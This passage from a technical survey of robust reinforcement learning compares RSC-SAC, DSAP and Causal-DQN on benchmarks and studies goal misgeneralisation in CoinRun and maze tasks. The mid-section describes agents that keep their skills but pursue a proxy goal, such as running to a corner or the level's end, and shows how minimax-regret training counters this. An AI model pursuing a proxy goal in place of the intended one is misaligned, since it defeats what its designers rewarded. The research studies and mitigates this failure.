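The Behavior task fits the scheme less well than the other tasks because its test changes how another driver acts, which is closer to altered dynamics than to a new combination of familiar features.

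Two baselines, labelled robust decision processes, train on states with added uniform or Gaussian noise. A third, ATLA, trains against a learned adversary that alters the agent's observations within set limits. The scores below are fractions of ordinary SAC's score on the unshifted version of each task.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Uniform noise, shifted | Gaussian noise, shifted | ATLA, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
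|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
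| Door | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC has the highest shifted score on every task, and on most of them the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. Its score drops by at most 8% on the unshifted tasks, although it learns more slowly than SAC. Training with noise often gives lower shifted scores than SAC, most clearly on Crossing, CarType and Lift. Adding small errors to familiar states does not prepare a policy for unfamiliar combinations, and it makes the familiar states harder to identify.

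Adding three further baselines did not change the overall result. A method that actively samples uncertain transitions came closest, scoring 0.83 on Crossing and 0.77 on CarType, but it scored 0.05 on Door. DBC, which learns similar representations for states with the same rewards and futures, hardly learned Door or Stack even without a shift, so its shifted scores on those tasks are weak evidence about its robustness.

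The third, MoCoDA, is the most similar to RSC-SAC because it also recombines parts of recorded states. It scored between 0.01 and 0.50 on the shifted tasks, and only between 0.41 and 0.79 on the unshifted ones. Ding and colleagues gave it an approximate causal graph instead of the true one it was designed to use, which may have lowered its scores.

### Which parts of the method matter

Removing parts of RSC-SAC lowered its shifted scores on both tasks below:

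| Version | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Without the swapping rule | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Without the causal graph | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Without the transition model | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary SAC | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Removing the swapping rule did the least harm, even though it is the part most directly connected to the confounder. Much of the gain on these two tasks therefore seems to come from training on a sparse model's predictions. The rule may matter more on other tasks, since both of these are composition tasks and Behavior's shift resembles a swap the least.

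In an example from Lift, Ding and colleagues generated cube trajectories after swapping values, once with the graph and once without it. Both sets mixed red and green cubes on both sides of the table, as intended, but without the graph the cubes no longer followed the paths seen in the real data.

To check whether sparsity alone explains the robustness, they also trained ordinary SAC with a penalty on its networks' first-layer weights. This helped with distraction correlations but not with composition correlations. A policy can ignore a cube's colour, but it has to use both the door's distance and the handle's height to open a door. It needs practice on new combinations of the two, which the penalty cannot provide.

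RSC-SAC worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of each batch. At 1% it was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it did badly even without a shift. The Brightness state has 24 numbers, so when half of each batch is altered, each number changes in only about 2% of samples. That would have been far too little in the worked driving example, where the simulator had to break the correlation in more than a third of the episodes because the car could not see the traffic. In the Brightness task the car can see the traffic, so it needs only a small amount of training on busy nights.

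Ding and colleagues also tested resistance to ordinary noise on Lift. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, RSC-SAC scored 0.94, close to the 0.96 of a policy trained on noise of that size and well above SAC's 0.77. With ten times as much noise, all the methods scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and their scores varied too much between runs to rank them.

### What the comparison leaves out

The noise baselines are a weak substitute for distributionally robust training. They average over random disturbances, whereas DR-SAC approximately solves the robust Bellman equation. ATLA trains against an adversary, but that adversary alters only the agent's observations, not the real state. The results therefore show that these forms of robustness fail against reversed correlations, but provide less evidence about training against a worst-case transition model. The driving example gives reason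 to doubt that an uncertainty ball would have helped, but Ding and colleagues did not test one.

The results also include no domain-randomisation baseline. Ding and colleagues argue that designers usually cannot manipulate the hidden workings of the real world, and that in a complex system it is hard to know which variables to randomise. Both points are fair, but all eight tasks run in simulators, where someone who knew about the correlation could have sampled brightness and traffic independently. Comparing RSC-SAC with a policy trained that way would show how much performance it loses by generating the missing combinations instead of collecting them. RSC-SAC has little room to improve on Brightness, CarType, Lift, Behavior and Crossing, but collected examples might well have helped on Wipe, Stack and Door, where it scored 0.85, 0.77 and 0.61.

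The same team designed the method and the benchmark, and the two suit each other because most of the shifted tests recombine features that the agent already knows, and the swapping rule generates such recombinations. A test with new colours or a heavier door would have required something other than recombining known features.

Finally, each state is a short list of 12 to 110 numbers that represent meaningful quantities. The swapping rule depends on this, because exchanging a single pixel between two camera images would not turn day into night. Ding and colleagues suggest using generative models to separate images into meaningful factors, but did not try this. A method that works on images is needed because image-based policies have similar weaknesses. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two large robot models, OpenVLA and π0, did substantially worse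 when the brightness, table texture, irrelevant objects or spatial arrangement changed.

### Retests and extensions

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) included RSC-SAC in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. On versions of Door and Lift with correlated features, RSC-SAC earned steadier rewards during training than ATLA and DBC. They note that it may need to train more efficiently, because it generates extra data while it learns. This is only partly a replication, because two of the researchers also worked on the original RSC-SAC paper, and the disturbances were present during training as well as testing, so the agents did not face an unseen reversal.

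*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024), by members of the original team, extends the model to learning from recorded data. It adds a second hidden variable that affects the recorded actions, so the model covers both state and action confounding. The algorithm learns features of the current state and action, features of the next state, and a sparse matrix that links the two. It then estimates how unfamiliar each possible step is and subtracts this from the expected reward when it plans. The planner therefore tends to avoid steps that the data cover poorly, whereas RSC-SAC generates artificial transitions to fill gaps in the data.

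BECAUSE averaged a 73.3% success rate on nine tasks that matched the recordings and 43.0% on nine that did not. When Lin and colleagues removed the causal structure by letting every feature influence every other, the rates fell to 57.9% and 33.2%. Without the penalty for unfamiliar steps, they were 64.4% and 32.4%. The causal structure helped in both settings, but BECAUSE's success rate was still 30.3 percentage points lower on the tasks that did not match the recordings.

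Only the Lift tasks changed a correlation, again between a cube's colour and its position. The other two groups changed the number of doors to open or the number of pedestrians, so the 43.0% combines different kinds of generalisation. The method also assumes that the links in the matrix are the same in the recordings and at deployment.

A different extension concerns agents that receive both a state and a goal, such as a picture or description of how the blocks should end up. In *DSAP* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a hidden cause can affect both the state and the goal. For example, an object's shape influences how the scene looks now and how it will look once the task is complete. The policy then learns a relation between state and goal that changes with the shape.

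If the hidden cause were observable, one could remove its influence with a backdoor adjustment, the kind of reweighting that corrected the doctor's records. Since it is hidden, Wang and colleagues use a learned causal graph of the environment in its place. DSAP, short for deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning, works as follows:

1. Fit a model of how each part of the state depends on the previous state and action, with a penalty that keeps the graph sparse.
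2. Sample several graphs, use each to compress the state into a summary without irrelevant parts, and average the summaries.
3. Give the policy the summary, the goal and a graph, and average its actions over several samples.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Lift, Wipe and Stack, but with different shifts from the ones Ding and colleagues used. In Lift, the cube became a sphere. In Wipe, the table had more friction. In Stack, the blocks changed shape and colour, and an immovable black block stood in the way.

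| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| GRADER, an earlier method with a causal graph | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without the state summary | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |

DSAP clearly outperforms GRADER on Wipe, but its lead on Lift and Stack is smaller than the variation between the ten runs. Results from the two weakened versions of DSAP suggest that both the graph and the summary contribute. None of the three tests reverses a correlation between features, and RSC-SAC is not among the baselines, so the results do not show whether DSAP or RSC-SAC would cope better with heavy traffic at night.

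It is also uncertain how well a graph can stand in for a hidden cause. The adjustment is valid only if the graph blocks every route by which that cause connects the state to the agent's action. Wang and colleagues prove that the graph is identifiable when the agent observes all the state variables and some standard assumptions hold, but an identifiable graph may not reflect everything the hidden cause does. For example, more friction makes a table harder to wipe without changing which variables influence which. DSAP still did well on that task, so its success there may come more from a compact state summary than from removing confounding. Like RSC-SAC, DSAP needs a state already divided into separate, meaningful parts, which Wang and colleagues name as its main limitation.

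## Mazes where the goal is nearly always in the same corner

In most of Ding and colleagues' tasks, the correlation linked features of the simulated world, such as traffic and daylight. A correlation can also come from the program that generates the training levels (complete environments, such as a maze with a particular layout). If that program nearly always puts the reward in the same corner, an agent can learn to go to the corner instead of looking for the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in small mazes and compares domain randomisation with methods that search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

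### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is a well-known example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

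Observers have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit. In ordinary levels, "run to the right" and "run to the end wall" produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But its critic, which predicts future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

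A proxy goal calls for almost the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced agents' reliance on such a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a guide unless the region containing the cheese was quite large.

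### Three tasks and their level generators

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Each task has one generator that produces ordinary levels, where the proxy works, and another that produces mostly distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour.

| Task | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
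|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Both on the same square | Each placed independently |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Cheese on a dish comes closest to the confounding in the driving example. The ordinary generator draws one random square and puts both objects there, so the draw is a common cause of their positions and neither position affects the other. The distinguishing generator draws a separate square for each object, which breaks the correlation just as randomising brightness independently of traffic does.

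In Keys and chests, the choice of generator determines the number of keys and the number of chests, so few keys always come with many chests. The proxy is not purely spurious, because the mouse needs a key to open a chest, but the usefulness of another key changes.

In Cheese in the corner, the generator is a common cause only in a looser sense. The corner never moves, so the cheese's position has no second variable to correlate with. The correlation is between two events, reaching the corner and earning the reward, and it holds only while the generator keeps putting the cheese there.

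The mouse can see the whole maze, including the cheese, so an ideal learner would go to the cheese if even a tiny share of training levels were distinguishing. The correlation therefore does harm here only because learning is imperfect, unlike in the driving example, where the car could not see the traffic.

### How a wrong goal can be nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a non-distinguishing level as one where every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. The definitions treat the two goals differently because they are meant to capture whether training on a level can discourage pursuit of the proxy.

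Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. At deployment, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$. Suppose also that training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly at deployment, where its true return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

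The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and, in each distinguishing level, is one of those that do badly on the true goal. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

$$\text{average shortfall in training} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 \;=\; \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

At deployment, the policy loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels. For example, if $C = 0.9$ and 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 at deployment.

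This proves that averaging permits goal misgeneralisation, but not that training will produce it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that if no level distinguishes two goals, because they have the same optimal policies in every training setting, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

The goal an agent learns depends on what its network picks up most easily and on what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then had them choose between pairs of other objects. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on two goals in succession kept some preference for features of the first. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco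 and colleagues' experiments, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that the same kind of feature will always become the proxy.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Instead of averaging over levels, one can train for the worst level, but the result depends on how "worst" is defined. The regret of a policy in a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best possible return there:

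$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\theta) - J(\pi,\theta).$$

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, whereas the distributionally robust training described so far chooses the policy whose smallest return is largest. The two can disagree when some levels allow higher returns than others. Suppose the best possible return is 0.1 in level A and 1 in level B:

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Worst return | Worst regret |
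|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two policies tie on worst-case return because no policy can score above 0.1 in level A. Worst-case training therefore doesn't reward improvement in level B, even if the limited policy scores badly there because it goes to the wrong corner. Regret compares a policy's return with the best achievable return in the same level, so it reveals this failure.

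Maximising worst-case return can even select a useless policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy that earns 0 in both of two levels with one that earns 100 in one level and $-1$ in the other. The useless policy has the better worst-case return, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the other policy. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies regret to supervised learning when the test data may be a reweighted version of the training data.

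Some maze levels are impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies to maximise their worst-case return in Cheese in the corner, impossible levels made up about 80% of those chosen for training in most runs, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The policies failed even when the cheese was in its usual corner, probably because the mouse rarely received a reward. Under minimax regret, an impossible level scores zero because no policy could have done better.

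### Why minimax regret avoids the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a guarantee for minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable value, its average return at deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of levels.

The guarantee assumes that the policy observes which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels. A policy that followed the proxy at the expense of the true goal would have high regret in some distinguishing level, and an adversary that maximises regret would choose that level for training.

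The proof doesn't depend on the proxy or on how often distinguishing levels appear in training, so it covers failures of skill as well as wrong goals. But in the theorem for averaging, $\varepsilon$ limits only the average shortfall, so a policy can fail completely on 1% of levels and still be within 0.01 of the optimum. In the theorem for minimax regret, $\varepsilon$ limits the shortfall in the worst level, which is much harder to achieve, and the theorem does not show how to do it. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the maximum, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

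### Searching for high-regret levels

Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design, in which the designer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings during training. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the choice does not depend on how well the agent is doing. Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent and comparing the two agents' returns. Both agents get the same return on an impossible level, so its estimated regret is zero.

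Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods. One is robust prioritised level replay, from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It keeps a buffer of up to 4,096 levels and alternates at random between two kinds of training cycle:

1. In about two thirds of cycles, draw new levels from the training distribution, run the policy on them without updating it, and estimate its regret. Keep a level in the buffer if its regret is high enough.
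2. In the other cycles, choose levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. Train the policy on them and update their regret estimates.

The policy learns only from levels in the buffer. This discards usable experience, but Jiang and colleagues show that also training on the randomly drawn levels can move the policy away from minimax regret and towards good average performance. Their guarantee applies once the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, but they do not prove that training reaches one.

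The other method, ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022), also creates new levels by editing those it has just used for training. In the main experiments, it made 12 small random changes to each level it edited, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. These edits never moved the cheese out of the corner or separated it from the dish, so ACCEL could produce more distinguishing levels only by editing existing ones.

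Both methods need an estimate of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that computing regret exactly is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The "max-latest" estimator subtracts the current policy's average return on a level from the highest return any attempt achieved on that level during training. The "oracle-latest" estimator replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates for each maze. For the cheese tasks, this requires only the shortest path. In Keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 orders for collecting the objects. Most real tasks have no such oracle, so the oracle-latest results indicate what better regret estimates could achieve.

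### How rare the informative levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels drawn from the distinguishing generator between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested each policy on 256 new levels from that generator.

Policies trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the corner and Keys and chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a dish. Below these thresholds, the policies still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

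The thresholds partly reflect how easily the network can learn the proxy. In Cheese on a dish, the mouse's input includes six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias the mouse towards the dish. With one copy of each, domain randomisation was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made domain randomisation much less robust but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The averaging theorem does not predict any of these thresholds, because nobody measured $\varepsilon$ separately.

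Regret-based training succeeded at lower shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the corner, both methods worked with either estimator when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations worked at still lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. At the lowest share, a cheese run draws roughly 1.6 million new levels, of which about 16 come from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL can keep those levels in its buffer and make many variants of them, whereas domain randomisation uses each one only briefly. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the regret-based combinations overall. Some regret-trained policies also performed poorly at certain cheese positions when tested on every possible position.

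The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also have to test levels without training on them. Extra training time alone does not seem to explain their advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation on Cheese on a dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising, as expected if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

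If the designer knew that the cheese's position mattered, they could randomise it in every level, and ordinary training would work. Minimax regret is most useful when the generator occasionally produces the right variation but the designer doesn't know which variation matters.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than level replay with the same estimator, and worse than domain randomisation. The problem is that max-latest can detect a failure only if some attempt at the level has done better. A mouse heading for the corner may occasionally run into the cheese, and that one success shows what return is possible. But a policy rarely earns a high return by chance in a level with only three chests. If the best possible return is close to 3 but no attempt has earned more than 2, a policy that averages 2 has an estimated regret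 of zero and a true regret of almost 1.

The adversary then gains nothing by favouring the distinguishing levels, and they were no more common in training than in the original mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage here, because biased estimates misled it more than they misled level replay. The true regret may also be small in this task. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour to collect unnecessary keys reduces the value of later chests by only about 5%, unless the episode runs out of time. A modest error in the estimated maximum could hide a loss of that size.

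*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in other mazes. Existing regret estimators missed the hardest levels, such as those where the agent must fetch a key before reaching the goal. Level replay also failed in larger mazes, where random generation seldom produces useful levels. Mead and colleagues' estimator instead looks for moments when the agent's prospects fall below its own highest earlier value prediction. This worked better, but an overoptimistic prediction can make an impossible level look valuable. They therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels that it has not solved yet.

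An alternative is to choose levels by "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current policy's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The method doesn't require an estimate of the best possible return. But a mouse that nearly always ignores the cheese would rarely succeed on distinguishing levels, so those levels would score almost as low as impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that researchers had not yet studied this method as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

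### Reachable, correctly rewarded and visible levels

The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose. Level replay can reuse only levels the generator has produced. Like an opponent restricted to a KL ball, it can make rare combinations more common but cannot create missing ones, so it cannot supply distinguishing levels if the generator produces none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to a random square, separate it from the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. With either estimator, it filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the original generator produced none. The designer had to let the program move the cheese, but didn't need to identify the corner as a proxy.

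The distinguishing levels must also reward the true goal correctly. Suppose the simulator registered success by checking whether the mouse was in the corner, because the cheese had always been there. A mouse that went straight to the corner would then have zero regret in every level, so the adversary could find no level that exposed the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be least reliable in such rare situations. Other methods may need less information about rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal when it continued to learn on levels with displaced coins, without any reward information from those levels.

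The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical but require opposite turns. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one $-1$, so the best an agent can do is choose at random, with a regret of 1 in both mazes. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, and their regret is never higher than that. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and may never train it on the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then minimising the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeating the process. This helps only if the agent can tell the remaining levels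 apart from the earlier ones.

A hidden confounder can make that impossible. In the driving example, suppose the designer includes the usual environment, where brightness agrees with traffic 95% of the time, and a changed one where it agrees half the time. The car cannot tell them apart from a single decision. The best possible returns are 0.95 and 0.80:

| Policy | Usual return | Changed return | Worst return | Worst regret |
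|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow brightness | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Follow the sensor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Follow brightness one third of the time, otherwise the sensor | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Minimax regret selects the mixed policy, which still uses the shortcut a third of the time, because never using the shortcut would lower the return by 0.15 when nothing has changed. Training for the worst return failed in the mazes, but here it selects the sensor.

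## Atari games learned from a player who sees more

The mice in the maze experiments learned from their own moves. An agent that learns from recordings of another player also faces action confounding, because the player may have acted on information missing from the recordings. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) studied this problem in twelve Atari games in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An expert program played with the full screen in view, and an agent had to learn each game from recordings with part of the screen masked. Their method, Causal-DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the return from each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction.

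### A hidden opponent in Pong

In a confounded decision process, the environment draws a hidden variable $u_t$ at every step, independently of everything that happened before. The demonstrator, whose play the learner studies, sees both the state and $u_t$. Three equations then produce the action, the reward and the next state:

$$a_t = f_A(s_t,u_t), \qquad r_t = f_R(s_t,a_t,u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_S(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

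The recordings contain the states, actions and rewards but not $u_t$. When the learner plays, its own policy replaces $f_A$ and depends only on $s_t$, while the other two equations stay the same. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes this replacement as removing the arrow from the hidden variable to the action in the causal diagram.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Li and colleagues hid the score and the opponent's side of the screen from the learner. The demonstrator tends to play the ball to the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and cannot get back in time. As an invented example, suppose the opponent is in a corner half the time, and a centre shot wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent is there and 10% of the time otherwise. If the demonstrator plays to the centre only when the opponent is in a corner,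 centre shots in the recordings win 90% of the time. A learner that plays them without seeing the opponent wins 50% of the time.

### A lower bound from the recordings

The recordings still contain some reliable information. When the demonstrator chose action $a$ in state $s$, an order to take $a$ would have changed nothing, so the recorded reward is also the reward under the intervention. When the demonstrator chose something else, nobody knows what $a$ would have earned, except that it could not have been less than the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$. Averaging over both cases gives

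$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] \;\ge\; P(a \mid s)\,\tilde R(s,a) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\, r_{\min},$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the demonstrator's probability of choosing $a$ in $s$, and $\tilde R(s,a)$ is the average recorded reward. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind for single decisions.

In a longer task, the next state is also unknown whenever the demonstrator chose something else, so the bound assumes the worst one:

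$$
\begin{aligned}
\underline{Q}(s,a) ={}& P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline{V}(s')\Big] \\
&+ \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \underline{V}(s')\Big],
\end{aligned}
$$

with $\underline{V}(s') = \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$ and $\tilde P$ the recorded transition frequencies. This is the causal Bellman bound. Li and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, which never exceeds the true optimal value, provided that every action sometimes occurs in every state.

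A single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 shows the effect:

| Action | How often the demonstrator chose it | Average recorded reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| B | 70% | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The upper bound assumes a reward of 1 in the unknown cases. Ordinary learning selects A because its recorded average is higher, while choosing by the lower bound favours B, which has the better guarantee. The two ranges overlap, so the recordings are not enough to tell which action is better.

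That preference depends on the lowest possible reward. If no reward could fall below 0.5, the lower bounds would be 0.62 for A and 0.57 for B, and A would be the cautious choice too.

The bound also doesn't remove the bias. It gives the agent a minimum recovery rate to rely on, but the agent may still pick the worse action. In the doctor's records, half of all patients received the treatment, so the lower bounds are half the recorded recovery rates, or 22.5% with treatment and 37% without. An agent that follows the bound still withholds the treatment, even though it helps patients. For a single decision, if the demonstrator chose two actions equally often, the bounds always rank them in the same order as the recorded rates.

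### An uncertainty set that nobody has to size

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning already used an uncertainty set of the same form. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) borrows it from robust statistics, where it describes data with a share of arbitrary errors. For a contamination level $R$, the set is

$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \big\{(1-R)\,\tilde P(\cdot \mid s,a) + R\,q \;:\; q \text{ any distribution over states}\big\}.$$

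*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) interprets the causal bound as the worst case when an opponent sometimes chooses the next state. The next state follows the recorded frequencies with probability $1-R$, and the opponent chooses it freely with probability $R$. For the causal bound, $R = 1-P(a \mid s)$, the probability that the demonstrator took a different action, and the reward is the lowest possible whenever the opponent chooses.

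Causal-DQN is therefore a kind of distributionally robust training in which the data determine the radius. In the example, the radius is 0.7 for action A and 0.3 for action B. More recordings make these estimates more precise but do not shrink the radius, because the uncertainty comes from choices that the demonstrator never made.

The contamination set is somewhat smaller than a total-variation ball of the same radius. In the earlier backup, where the worst state was worth 0, a total-variation opponent with radius 0.2 lowered the average from 8.4 to 6.4. The contaminating opponent lowers it only to $0.8 \times 8.4 = 6.72$, because it must take a fifth of every outcome's probability and cannot take the whole 0.2 from the best outcome.

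*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shrinks the set further by letting the opponent choose only next states that can follow the action in the nominal model, on the grounds that other transitions are implausible. This would be dangerous with confounded recordings. Huang, Bo and Zhang describe a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. The demonstrator can feel the wind and steps forward only when it is safe, so the recordings never show a step forward ending in the lava, and the restriction would exclude that outcome. But a learner that cannot feel the wind will sometimes be blown in.

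The bound also pulls the learner towards the demonstrator's habits. The pessimistic term $\kappa = r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \underline{V}(s')$ is the same for every state and action, so the equation can be rearranged as

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \kappa + P(a \mid s)\,\big[\text{recorded value of } a - \kappa\big].$$

For each action, the learner multiplies how often the demonstrator chose it by how far its recorded value exceeds the worst case, then picks the action with the largest product. Over a long game, repeatedly multiplying by these frequencies makes the guarantee very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 20 steps ahead normally has a weight of about 0.82. If the demonstrator chose the relevant action 90% of the time at each step, the reward's weight in the bound is about 0.1. The ranking of actions can still be useful even when the guaranteed return is close to the minimum.

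### How Causal-DQN learns

Causal-DQN learns the bound without estimating $P(a \mid s)$ separately:

1. Let the demonstrator play, and store each masked screen with the action, the reward and the next masked screen.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions.
3. For the action that the demonstrator took, set the usual DQN target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
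4. For every other action, set the target to $r_{\min}$ plus the discounted value of the worst next state.
5. Adjust the network towards the targets for all the actions.

If the demonstrator chose an action in 30% of its visits to a state, 30% of that action's targets are ordinary and 70% are pessimistic. The network learns their average, which is the lower bound. To find the worst next state, the program draws states at random and takes the one with the lowest predicted value. This sample can miss the true minimum, and the learned value is then too high to be a guaranteed lower bound.

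The detailed version of the algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. These random actions are not confounded, so the learner's data are partly experimental.

### Results on twelve games

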